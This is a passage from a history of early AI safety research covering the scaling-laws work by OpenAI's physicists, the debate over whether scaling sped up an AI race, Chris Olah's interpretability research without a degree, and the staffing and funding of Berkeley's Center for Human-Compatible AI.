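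OpenAI's physicists may well have arrived in this way. Kaplan and Amodei were close friends, Kaplan and McCandlish had worked on related problems in quantum gravity, and McCandlish and Henighan had both studied physics at Stanford. The evidence is circumstantial, because these sources contain no public account from any of the four of who recruited whom. McCandlish, a postdoc, was the kind of person Kaplan had expected a company to hire. Kaplan thought established physicists like himself were the least likely to switch, but he avoided much of the difficulty by remaining a professor.

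### How many examples to use at once

The 2018 paper dealt with how much a laboratory can speed up training by adding processors. Before each adjustment to a network's weights, a computer works out the gradient, the direction of change that reduces the error fastest. Using all the data would take too long, so the computer uses a sample, called a batch. Different processors can work on different parts of a batch at the same time, so the largest useful batch determines how much adding processors can help.

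A small batch gives a poor estimate of the gradient because individual examples pull the weights in different directions. A very large batch gives an excellent estimate, but doubling it again hardly improves the estimate and costs twice as much. McCandlish and colleagues estimated where one situation turns into the other with a quantity they called the gradient noise scale. Its simpler version is

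$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $|G|^2$ is the squared length of the true gradient, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. Averaging over $B$ examples divides that variance by $B$, so the noise is as large as the signal when $B$ equals the noise scale.

Suppose the noise scale is 1,000, and that training would take 1,000 steps with perfect gradients. The theory gives the following costs:

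| Examples per batch | Steps needed | Total examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 examples makes training more than five times as fast while using less than twice as much computation. A further increase to 10,000 reduces the number of steps by less than half and uses more than five times as much computation.

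The derivation relied on what the paper called "many unfounded assumptions", including that the best next step is also best for training as a whole. The researchers tested the theory by training networks with many different batch sizes on image classification, language modelling, Atari games and Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 examples for a simple image model to at least 10 million for Dota, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of about ten. The prediction was much too low for some image-generating models. The full Dota game was too expensive to test properly, so as a lower bound the researchers used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team had already chosen.

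The noise scale also grows during training, because the gradient shrinks more than its variation between examples does. Larger models ended up with larger noise scales, but only because they reached a lower error; at the same error, size made little difference. This mattered for the next project because one curve could describe the best batch size for models of many sizes.

### The scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3, and perfect predictions would give a loss of 0.

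*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how this loss depends on a model's size and training. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, on 20 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters (weights) to 1.5 billion. The researchers also varied the amount of text, computing power, batch size, the length of text the model could see at once and the network's shape.

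If a model has enough data and trains for long enough, its loss follows a simple formula:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N},\qquad \alpha_N\approx 0.076,\quad N_c\approx 8.8\times10^{13}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters. The constant $N_c$ depends on how the researchers divided the text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent $\alpha_N$ determines how much a larger model reduces the loss. Multiplying $N$ by ten cuts the loss by about 16 per cent, because $10^{-0.076}$ is about 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.74 for 150 million parameters and 2.30 for 1.5 billion. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token therefore rises from about 6.5 to 10 per cent.

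The loss falls by 16 per cent whether the model grows from one million to ten million parameters or from one billion to ten billion, so a laboratory can train small models to estimate how well a large one will do. But halving the loss requires a model about 9,000 times larger.

Data and computing power follow the same kind of formula, with different exponents:

| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Condition |
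|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | Enough data, full training |
| Tokens of text | 0.095 | 20% | A large model that stops training when it ceases to improve |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 11% | Best choice of model size and batch size |

The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3 per cent of that of GPT-2, which had 48 narrower layers. Only the total number of parameters made much difference, not counting the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into numbers. When the researchers counted the embeddings too, the trend was much less clear.

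Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. With ten times as much, they recommended making the model about five times larger, training it on only about twice as much text, and stopping well before it stopped improving. The usual practice of training a smaller model for longer wasted computing power.

They noticed that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from computing power would eventually fall below the lowest loss that the data allowed. They put the crossing point at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held.

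### What later research changed

The recommendation on how to spend computing power lasted two years. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. A laboratory with ten times the computing power should therefore use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, but it was a quarter of the size and learned from about four times as much text. It did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

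Part of the discrepancy came from leaving embeddings out of the 2020 parameter count. This makes little difference for a large model, but embedding tables can hold most of a very small model's parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares the counting methods for 16 models. The 2020 method understates the size of the smallest by 93.5 per cent and of the largest by 8.4 per cent. The largest model is therefore about 174 times the size of the smallest, but about 2,500 times by the 2020 count. If the data also grew 174-fold, the correct exponent for model size against computing power would be 0.50, but the 2020 count would give about 0.60. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.73, so the counting method can explain some of the error but probably not all of it.

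*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the difference largely to this way of counting combined with the small size of the 2020 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts more weight on the 2020 team's extrapolation from early stages of training, which favoured large models trained for fewer steps. Both explanations could be right.

The correction implies that GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and GPT-3 had only one or two. The rule is not optimal in every case, because it accounts only for the cost of training. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more data, because it is cheaper to run. The finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale still held after these revisions.

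### Did it take a physicist?

In 2025 remarks collected in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, Kaplan explained what his training contributed by saying that physicists learn to look at the big picture and "ask really dumb things". One such question is how much better a network gets if it is bigger. Answering it meant varying the size by a factor of about two million, plotting the results on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line.

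"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) compares its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. The scaling laws similarly leave out almost everything about the network except its size. A machine-learning researcher who had spent years improving network designs might have been reluctant to believe that the details mattered so little.

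Experience with noisy measurements probably helped more in 2018, when the paper was about noise, than in 2020, when the signal was easy to see. In the 2020 work, retraining the same model from a different random start changed the loss by about 0.02, while a tenfold increase in size changed it by about 0.4.

Others had found that learning follows power laws before the physicists did. Kaplan and colleagues cited work from 2001 on how performance improves with more data, and said that papers including one by Joel Hestness and others in 2017 were perhaps the closest to their own. The physicists liked simplicity, and they left out the embeddings because this gave cleaner curves. That choice later turned out to have distorted their advice.

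The 2020 paper had ten authors. The table gives each author's background when they first joined OpenAI and what they did on the paper.

| Author | Field of highest degree | Highest degree completed | Last post | Route of entry | Earlier safety publications | Work on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Physics | Doctorate | Professor, Johns Hopkins (kept) | Unknown | Unknown | Led the research |
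| Sam McCandlish | Physics | Doctorate | Postdoc, Boston University | Fellowship | Unknown | Led the research |
| Tom Henighan | Physics | Doctorate | Engineer, Beehive AI | Unknown | Unknown | Experiments on an older type of network |
| Tom Brown | Computational cognitive science | Unknown | Co-founder, Grouper | Unknown | Unknown | Transformer code |
| Benjamin Chess | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Text data |
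| Rewon Child | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Transformer code |
| Scott Gray | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Transformer code |
| Alec Radford | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Transformer code and text data |
| Jeffrey Wu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Text data |
| Dario Amodei | Physics | Doctorate | Google Brain | Unknown | Yes | Guidance |

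Four of the ten were physicists and Brown was not. The other five's backgrounds are unknown, so the share of physicists is between 40 and 90 per cent. Only the four physicists are known to have had doctorates, so the share with doctorates is between 40 and 100 per cent.

The last column is more informative than the percentages. Physicists chose the questions and led the analysis, but none of the four built the fast transformer code or the text data. Without the code and data, they would have had nothing to measure. The paper is therefore good evidence that a few physicists were useful in a group that already had strong engineers, but much weaker evidence for staffing a whole group with physicists.

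Amodei did not recommend studying physics as a way into the field. He told Wiblin in 2017 that he saw no particular reason for a young student who wanted to do machine learning to take a doctorate in anything else. He also said that people from related fields could convert their skills fairly easily and sometimes brought a different perspective. These views are consistent, because someone with a physics doctorate already has that perspective, while a student would have to spend years acquiring it. Amodei was speaking before the scaling research, though, and may have come to value physics more highly afterwards.

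Physicists may also have done well for reasons largely unrelated to what they studied. A physics doctorate selects for mathematical ability, and many who finish one want to move to better-paid or more practical work. Investors at Sequoia Capital, in *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, asked whether the later influx of theoretical physicists into AI laboratories reflected special abilities or "just herd behavior". Four people who probably came partly through friends are not enough evidence to answer that. We would need to know how many physicists tried this kind of research and failed.

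### Safety research, or a faster race?

The people who studied scaling also helped build the large models, as the journalist Karen Hao describes in *Empire of AI* (2025). After his first GPT model, Radford collected more text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand graphics processors in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to provide. At the time, a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others thought gradual growth would be more scientific and predictable.

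GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The Hertz Foundation calls Kaplan instrumental in building it, and The Org credits McCandlish's research with predicting results at that scale. Under the 2020 scaling formula, a model the size of GPT-3 should have a loss about 30 per cent lower than a model the size of GPT-2, if it has enough data.

Amodei and his colleagues had serious reasons to regard scaling research as part of safety research. He told Wiblin that OpenAI as an institution believed one had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that a laboratory at the forefront was better placed to build safety into the final system. The team's experience supported this argument, because they could not get learning from human feedback to work on a language model until they had GPT-2. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation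 about human values and preferences". With only weak models, researchers could not test whether people could teach a machine these values and preferences.

Researchers could also use scaling laws to predict roughly how good the next model would be, and so prepare their tests and safeguards before it existed. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up quickly without releasing the model immediately, to gain time ahead of less careful competitors. On this view, somebody was going to build such models, and it was better for people who worried about them to do it first.

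Critics reply that the researchers helped create the race they wanted to win. A published formula for turning computing power into better models is useful to everyone, including companies with no interest in safety. GPT-3 then showed that spending heavily on scale worked. Hao reports that it prompted DeepMind, where Irving had been circulating a memo in favour of language models, to put more resources into them, and that researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. If safety research needs time, bringing powerful systems forward by years may do more harm than the research does good. In 2017 Amodei had told Wiblin that his work might speed up AI progress a little but that this was "probably a minor effect", which would be hard to say of GPT-3.

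Hao concludes that no other company was about to take the same path as OpenAI, even though Google had invented the transformer and the 2017 work on power laws was already public. Google's leaders did not combine their efforts even after GPT-3, Meta's were not interested, and the very large investments came only after ChatGPT at the end of 2022. This is good evidence against the claim that someone else would have built GPT-3 at about the same time. It also makes it harder to blame the scaling-laws paper for the race, since most executives who could have acted on it in 2020 did not.

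Scaling laws also give limited warning, because they predict loss, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model will be able to write a convincing lie or a computer virus. Kaplan and colleagues recognised the general problem and compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which does not show which inventions produced it. Their discussion of future work covered images, theory and faster ways to train large models, but not safety.

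The case for measuring scaling does not necessarily justify building GPT-3. The models in the scaling-laws paper were no larger than GPT-2, and those in the 2020 research on summaries were only a few times larger. The safety team clearly needed language models at least as good as GPT-2 for its work on human feedback, but its published experiments from that time do not show that it needed one a hundred times larger.

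## Judging candidates without degrees: early interpretability research

The physicists who studied scaling at OpenAI had doctorates in physics rather than machine learning, but Chris Olah, who led its interpretability team until December 2020, had no degree. Interpretability researchers study what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. When Olah began this work at Google Brain, very few others were doing it and there was almost no formal training, so employers had to judge candidates largely by the work they had already done.

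Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that interpretability matters for safety because a network can give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail when circumstances change. He called the research urgent, but he also said that a network has more units than anyone can read, so understanding each one might not help people correct the system. Olah said in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that researchers who could not understand a whole system might still be able to check whether it was manipulating someone, or catch some of its faults in time to start again.

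### Olah's route to Google

Olah described his career in a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, published in August 2021. He belonged to HackLab, a community workshop in Toronto, when police raided another member's house around the time of a G20 summit and mistook the member's hobby chemicals for explosives. Olah, then in his first year at university, went to the man's bail hearings and later took a year off to attend the trial, which ended in acquittal. During long quiet periods in the case, he designed 3D printers and free software for them.

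In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 $100,000 to spend two years on a project instead of going to university. He thought the approval helped him more than the money, because the adults in his life stopped objecting. About a year later he switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen was writing a textbook on neural networks and trying out the material in a seminar series in Toronto. He treated Olah much like one of his graduate students for six months or a year.

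Olah then emailed laboratories to ask whether he could visit, and gave talks on his results, which he called "very modestly interesting". He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning professor in Montreal, and was offered a doctoral place, which he never took up. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, which then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years.

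Google took much less of a risk in hiring Olah than it would have in hiring a stranger based on his website, because his future colleagues heard him explain his work and then watched him do it for two years before he became a full-time employee. Google could hire him without a degree, but almost all US visas required one, so he needed a visa for people of "extraordinary ability".

Amodei cited Olah to illustrate the higher technical bar for people without degrees. He told Wiblin, slightly inaccurately, that Olah had never been to college. Olah was still at Google at the time, so his case was better evidence of Google's flexibility than of OpenAI's.

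### Explaining other people's ideas

Many of Olah's early contributions to machine learning were illustrations of difficult ideas. By his own account, he may for a while have been the best person in the world at combining art and machine learning, though he was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning. His most popular tutorial, on a type of network called an LSTM, had several million readers. He advised others to look for useful combinations of skills, because fewer people compete in those than in a single skill that universities already teach.

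By 2017 Olah had helped to found *Distill*, an online academic journal for clear explanations and interactive diagrams. He thought that research fields build up "research debt" when people keep adding results without explaining them well. People who wrote good explanations usually published them as blog posts, which did little for an academic career. He hoped that a peer-reviewed journal would let universities count this work when they hired and promoted people.

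Olah later decided that he had been wrong about this. Flexible employers judged a blog post on its merits anyway, and traditional ones found *Distill* too strange to count, so the journal could sway few of them. On his analysis, a laboratory willing to hire someone like him would probably not have needed the journal's approval. A good tutorial could also take five times as much work as an ordinary paper, and people usually wrote one because they badly wanted to. *Distill* did show what an interactive article could look like.

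### Changing the picture instead of the network

Like the adversarial attacks that Ian Goodfellow studied, feature visualisation changes a picture and leaves the network's weights alone. It continues until a chosen neuron, one of the network's units, responds strongly. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's response to a picture $x$, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on the neuron's response, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose a neuron subtracts the brightness of the right pixel from that of the left. If both pixels start equally grey, the steps brighten the left one and darken the right one until a sharp edge separates them, which shows that the neuron is an edge detector.

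In this example, anyone could have worked that out from the two weights. Deeper in a network, a neuron's weights apply to other neurons instead of pixels, and the picture is much easier to understand than the weights. Olah's 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, used the example of a neuron that responded to photographs of dogs. It was unclear from the photographs whether the neuron detected heads, snouts or fur. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which suggested that the neuron detected heads.

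The method developed from DeepDream, which Alex Mordvintsev discovered. DeepDream strengthened the response of a whole layer of neurons and filled pictures with psychedelic colours and creatures that Olah called dog slugs. Olah dropped his other projects to work on it, and the pictures became famous in 2015. He later felt that the team had not properly understood the results when they were getting all the attention. An employer who judged his portfolio by popularity might have valued DeepDream above the later work that turned it into a research tool.

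### Three claims about neural networks

Olah wanted to build a research group around his own approach to interpretability, and around 2018 he moved to OpenAI and founded one, called Clarity. It mostly studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and is often a single neuron.
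2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks trained for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) presents three speculative claims about neural networks and compares them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept versions of Schwann's first two claims, but the third was badly wrong.

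The best evidence for the first two claims came from curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels, facing in a particular direction. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The adjusted pictures show curves |
| Photographs | The strongest responses are to curves facing the expected way |
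| Artificial pictures | The neurons respond to drawn curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one detector's response fades and the next one's begins |
| Incoming weights | The weights contain a method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons use the detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handwritten weights | Weights set by hand produce detectors that behave much like the originals |

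The incoming weights show how a circuit works. A neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the response of each neuron in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs zero if the total is negative. It does this at every position in the picture, so the connection between two neurons can be a five-by-five grid of weights. Simpler curve detectors feed into the ones in the study. Where both face the same way, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one detects a matching piece of curve at each point along the line. Simpler detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights and reduce the response.

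The handwritten weights are the most convincing of the seven arguments. Olah said in his talk that the team had written a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. They could not have done that with only a plausible interpretation of a picture. The team also removed a neuron that detected heads and necks facing right, and the network began to misclassify animals facing that way.

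The team could not rule out a rare second kind of picture that also sets off a curve detector, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights did. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The network also seems to mix features it has already separated, since one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the information over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons, and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

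The third claim had the least support. The team had found curve detectors in four networks but called its evidence anecdotal. Olah noted in his talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Later research found many of the familiar early features in CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with captions, which made the claim more plausible for vision.

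By the time of the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Even in 2021, the largest circuit it had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, and GPT-3 was 3.5 million times larger.

### What the work asked of people

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours looking at neurons. Someone who wanted every experiment to produce a score would probably have disliked this work. Some neurons were puzzling at first, such as those that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. These turned out to help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

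The team also needed people who could build tools. Olah thought scientists undervalued web development, because people notice different things when they can explore data on a screen instead of reducing it to a summary statistic. Drawing and writing were useful during the research as well as afterwards. The researchers used feature visualisations as names for neurons, since a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409".

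Visual neuroscience was perhaps the closest thing to formal training for this research. Several of the tests on curve detectors are classic methods for studying brain cells, and neuroscientists pointed out weaknesses in the team's early methods. The team could learn a good deal by talking to them, without hiring one.

More seriously, the field had no agreed standard for good work. Some researchers wanted to score methods on a benchmark, while others wanted to test whether explanations helped the people who used them. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, which meant making claims about a small circuit and accepting that an experiment could prove those claims wrong. Competent assessors could therefore have disagreed about whether a candidate's portfolio contained any good research.

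### The six authors

The table of the authors of *Zoom In* leaves out the field of the highest degree, which is unknown for everyone except Olah.

| Author | Highest degree completed | Last post | Route of entry | Earlier safety publications | Work behind the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | None | Google Brain | Founded the team | Yes | First study of the weights; tools; most of the writing |
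| Nick Cammarata | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Curve detectors and larger circuits; tools |
| Ludwig Schubert | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Neurons that respond to fine detail beside smooth areas; tools |
| Gabriel Goh | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | First recurring pattern in the weights |
| Michael Petrov | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tools |
| Shan Carter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tools |

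Doctorate status is unknown for five of the six, so the share with doctorates could be anywhere from 0 to 83 per cent, and the count cannot show whether Olah's team had fewer degrees than others. The last column is more useful because it shows that five of the six built tools, which is the only contribution listed for Petrov and Carter. Rosters can also go out of date quickly. Carter appears under OpenAI in March 2020, but in a talk later that year Olah listed him among friends at other organisations.

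Olah knew at least two of the others well before the article. Schubert and Carter had written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with him (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). If he recruited them himself, he had already seen how they worked, which is better evidence than a portfolio. It is less clear how he came to choose Cammarata, Goh and Petrov.

### An open invitation

*Zoom In* ended its introduction by inviting readers to join the research through a public chat channel. It was the first article in a series that Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) described in *Thread* as a living document that might gain authors. The team also released the software behind its methods, so outsiders could do the same kind of work without asking OpenAI for anything.

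More than 300 people had joined the channel by the time of Olah's talk. About 20 were active, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. That is about one researcher for every 30 members, a share that may be too high if some of the ten were on Olah's own team.

Olah and colleagues thanked three channel members for detailed feedback. One of them, Stefan Sietzen, took many of the ideas further, and the team expected to publish his work in the series. In 2020 the team also thanked Chelsea Voss for suggestions about systems biology, and a year later she co-wrote *Curve Circuits* with Cammarata, Goh and three others (2021). She may already have been working at OpenAI, however, and it is unclear whether anyone got a job there through the channel.

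The channel had clear advantages over an interview for judging candidates. The team could watch someone work on a real problem for months, and the person could find out whether they enjoyed studying neurons. But it suited people who could afford to do unpaid research.

### How a portfolio can mislead

Olah believed that most institutions in machine learning cared mainly about impressive results, but publication was an imperfect test even of those. When the NeurIPS conference had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers, a paper that one group accepted had only a 50 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. An employer can avoid some of this randomness by reading a candidate's work directly, but only if they have the time and know the subject.

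The candidate also has to get someone to look at their work. Olah received many emails from strangers and thought 99 per cent of them were terrible. The good ones came from people who had read a researcher's papers and had thoughtful questions about them. Some of his own most useful emails were only a few paragraphs long, but he had read five of the recipient's papers before writing them. He recommended writing to somebody a little less famous.

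This is good advice for someone with a free week, but a talented person with a full-time job or children might have had no portfolio to show. Olah had two years of funding, and he acknowledged that people had to be able to support themselves to work on their own projects.

Olah also had unusually good contacts. Nielsen lived in the same city. Olah was friends with Amodei when Amodei was still a graduate student, and in 2012 or 2013, when Olah was about 20 and had no degree, the two of them had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told Olah that 3D printing did not seem valuable but was a great way to build skills. The remark annoyed Olah for years before he came to appreciate it.

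*Distill* had a similar problem because few people made interactive articles, and many of them either ran the journal or knew someone who did. Critics thought it was corrupt for the editors to publish there themselves. Olah disagreed, but understood why it looked that way. Even when candidates' work is public, judges can still favour their friends.

The successes are also much easier to find than the failures. The blog post *Stacked non-linearities* describes a plan for a podcast about people with unusual careers in AI, partly to inspire newcomers. Such a podcast will naturally feature people like Olah and is unlikely to feature someone who left university, spent two years on a portfolio and received no replies. Nobody knows how many such people there were.

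### Exceptions or a policy?

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI did not care very much about doctorates, though Google wanted one, in any field, for some positions as a sign of commitment. Daniel Ziegler, who had no doctorate, still had to show OpenAI that he could do the daily work. According to 80,000 Hours, he prepared for his interview with a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's safety team also accepted substitutes for a doctorate.

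Having no degree at all was much rarer. The five papers with roster counts so far list 31 different people, and Olah is the only one known to have had no degree. Many of the others' backgrounds are unknown, so there may have been more. Olah thought that Alec Radford had no doctorate and was not sure whether Radford had a first degree.

OpenAI probably had a policy of not requiring doctorates but still hired almost entirely from people who had been to university. Olah joined Google when deep learning was a small, fast-growing field, which he said made it easier to get in.

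Strangers often emailed him to ask whether they should go to university, and he thought almost all of them should. Not going had made it harder for him to find friends and partners, which he had not understood at the time. He made an exception for people who had already completed a large project without anyone making them do it. Even some of the Thiel fellows who did well had finished a degree before they turned 20.

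## Staffing a university centre: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Most researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had come to earn a degree, unlike Chris Olah, who got into AI safety without one. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched the centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Russell hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and start training the researchers who would continue the work. A university expects its doctoral students to leave after five or six years, so a centre that depends on them has to keep replacing its staff, while a company can keep good researchers for as long as they want to stay.

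### The launch grant

Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build a career in it. Researchers already working on safety could spend more time on it, and a well-funded group at a major university would help establish the subject as part of machine learning.

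Open Philanthropy was also studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres. This is limited evidence, because unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often. Open Philanthropy's confidence in Russell was probably more important. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

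Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant would cover between 56 and 74 per cent of the first year's budget, but only 16 per cent of a later year's. He had about $2.1 million from other sources, including $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust spread over ten years, but had already committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because the competition was strong and the decision was months away.

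Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown of the money by type of staff, but it said that long-term support would make recruitment easier. This makes sense for a group of doctoral students, since a professor who takes on a student needs several years of funding. Open Philanthropy stated its main doubt as a forecast, giving a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

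### Who belonged to the centre, and who paid them

The centre started with eight professors who already had university posts, so it did not have to hire any of them. Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. They also had other research to do, and Abbeel spent part of 2016 and 2017 as a research scientist at OpenAI.

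The table uses the headcount that Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, gave for September 2020.

| Kind of member | Number | Who paid | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead faculty | 9 | Their universities | Russell, Abbeel, Dragan |
| Affiliated faculty | 18 | Their universities | Niko Kolodny, a philosopher, who joined later |
| Doctoral students | About 25 | Gifts to the centre, outside fellowships | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adam Gleave |
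| Postdocs and other graduate researchers | About 5 | Gifts to the centre | Karthika Mohan |
| Research and operations staff | 5, possibly not counting research staff | Gifts, some of them through a separate non-profit | Andrew Critch, Mark Nitzberg |

Critch was the centre's first research scientist. He had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and had worked as a stock trader and as a research fellow at MIRI. According to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* on Timelines, he took leave from MIRI to help launch the centre and accepted the post in March 2018. Nitzberg, the executive director, had founded companies in computer vision. Rosie Campbell joined from the BBC's research department as assistant director in October 2017.

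The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit that Critch also helped to launch, could hire people for the centre without going through the university. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 in July 2017, mostly for contractors and part-time employees, because universities often struggle to spend money flexibly. BERI had already built web pages and helped to run events for the centre. It also employs Russell's assistant, who works at the centre.

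### Students who were already at Berkeley

Berkeley announced the centre at the end of August 2016. Anyone who applied for a doctorate that winter because of the announcement could not have started until autumn 2017, so the centre's first students had come to Berkeley for other reasons.

Hadfield-Menell arrived in 2013 with a master's degree from MIT. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell supervised him, and his research gradually turned towards safety. Jaime Fernández Fisac also arrived in 2013 and worked on control and robotics. He became interested in safety after taking a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the launch. Rohin Shah spent his first three years on program synthesis, in which a computer writes code to meet a specification. By autumn 2017 he was convinced that safety was important. He joined the centre and changed supervisors.

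Other early students included Vael Gates, supervised by Griffiths, and Thanard Kurutach, supervised by Abbeel and Russell. Michael Dennis had previously worked in theoretical computer science. Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, had worked with Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in 2016 on agents that can rewrite their own code. This work linked the centre to the universal AI research behind DeepMind's first safety team. Mohan joined as a postdoc in 2017, after a doctorate on causal inference at the University of California, Los Angeles.

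Shah and Hadfield-Menell both followed the route that Leike later recommended: they learned ordinary AI research first and turned to safety afterwards. The centre made this switch much easier, because students could make it without leaving their university, and they now had a professor willing to supervise safety work, a weekly seminar and other students to talk to. The students told Russell that these informal contacts mattered even more than the formal training.

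After that, the centre depended on Berkeley's admissions. The admissions committee for the university's AI laboratory, which included several of the centre's professors, noticed that more and more applicants mentioned the centre. A record six new students joined in autumn 2020. The professors could argue for an applicant who cared about safety, but the applicant still had to win a place at one of the most competitive AI laboratories in the world.

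### The roster count

The count covers 26 doctoral students and two postdocs who belonged to the centre at some time between its launch and the end of 2021. Their names come from CHAI's *Our People*, a current staff page that also lists former members, and from the centre's progress reports. The count leaves out Paria Rashidinejad, now a postdoc, who was publishing with Russell by 2020, but the page gives no dates for her.

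The list is probably incomplete. It implies that the centre had 21 doctoral students in September 2020, but Russell counted roughly 25 at the time. People who left early without a degree are the most likely to be missing, so the list may overstate how well the centre kept its students.

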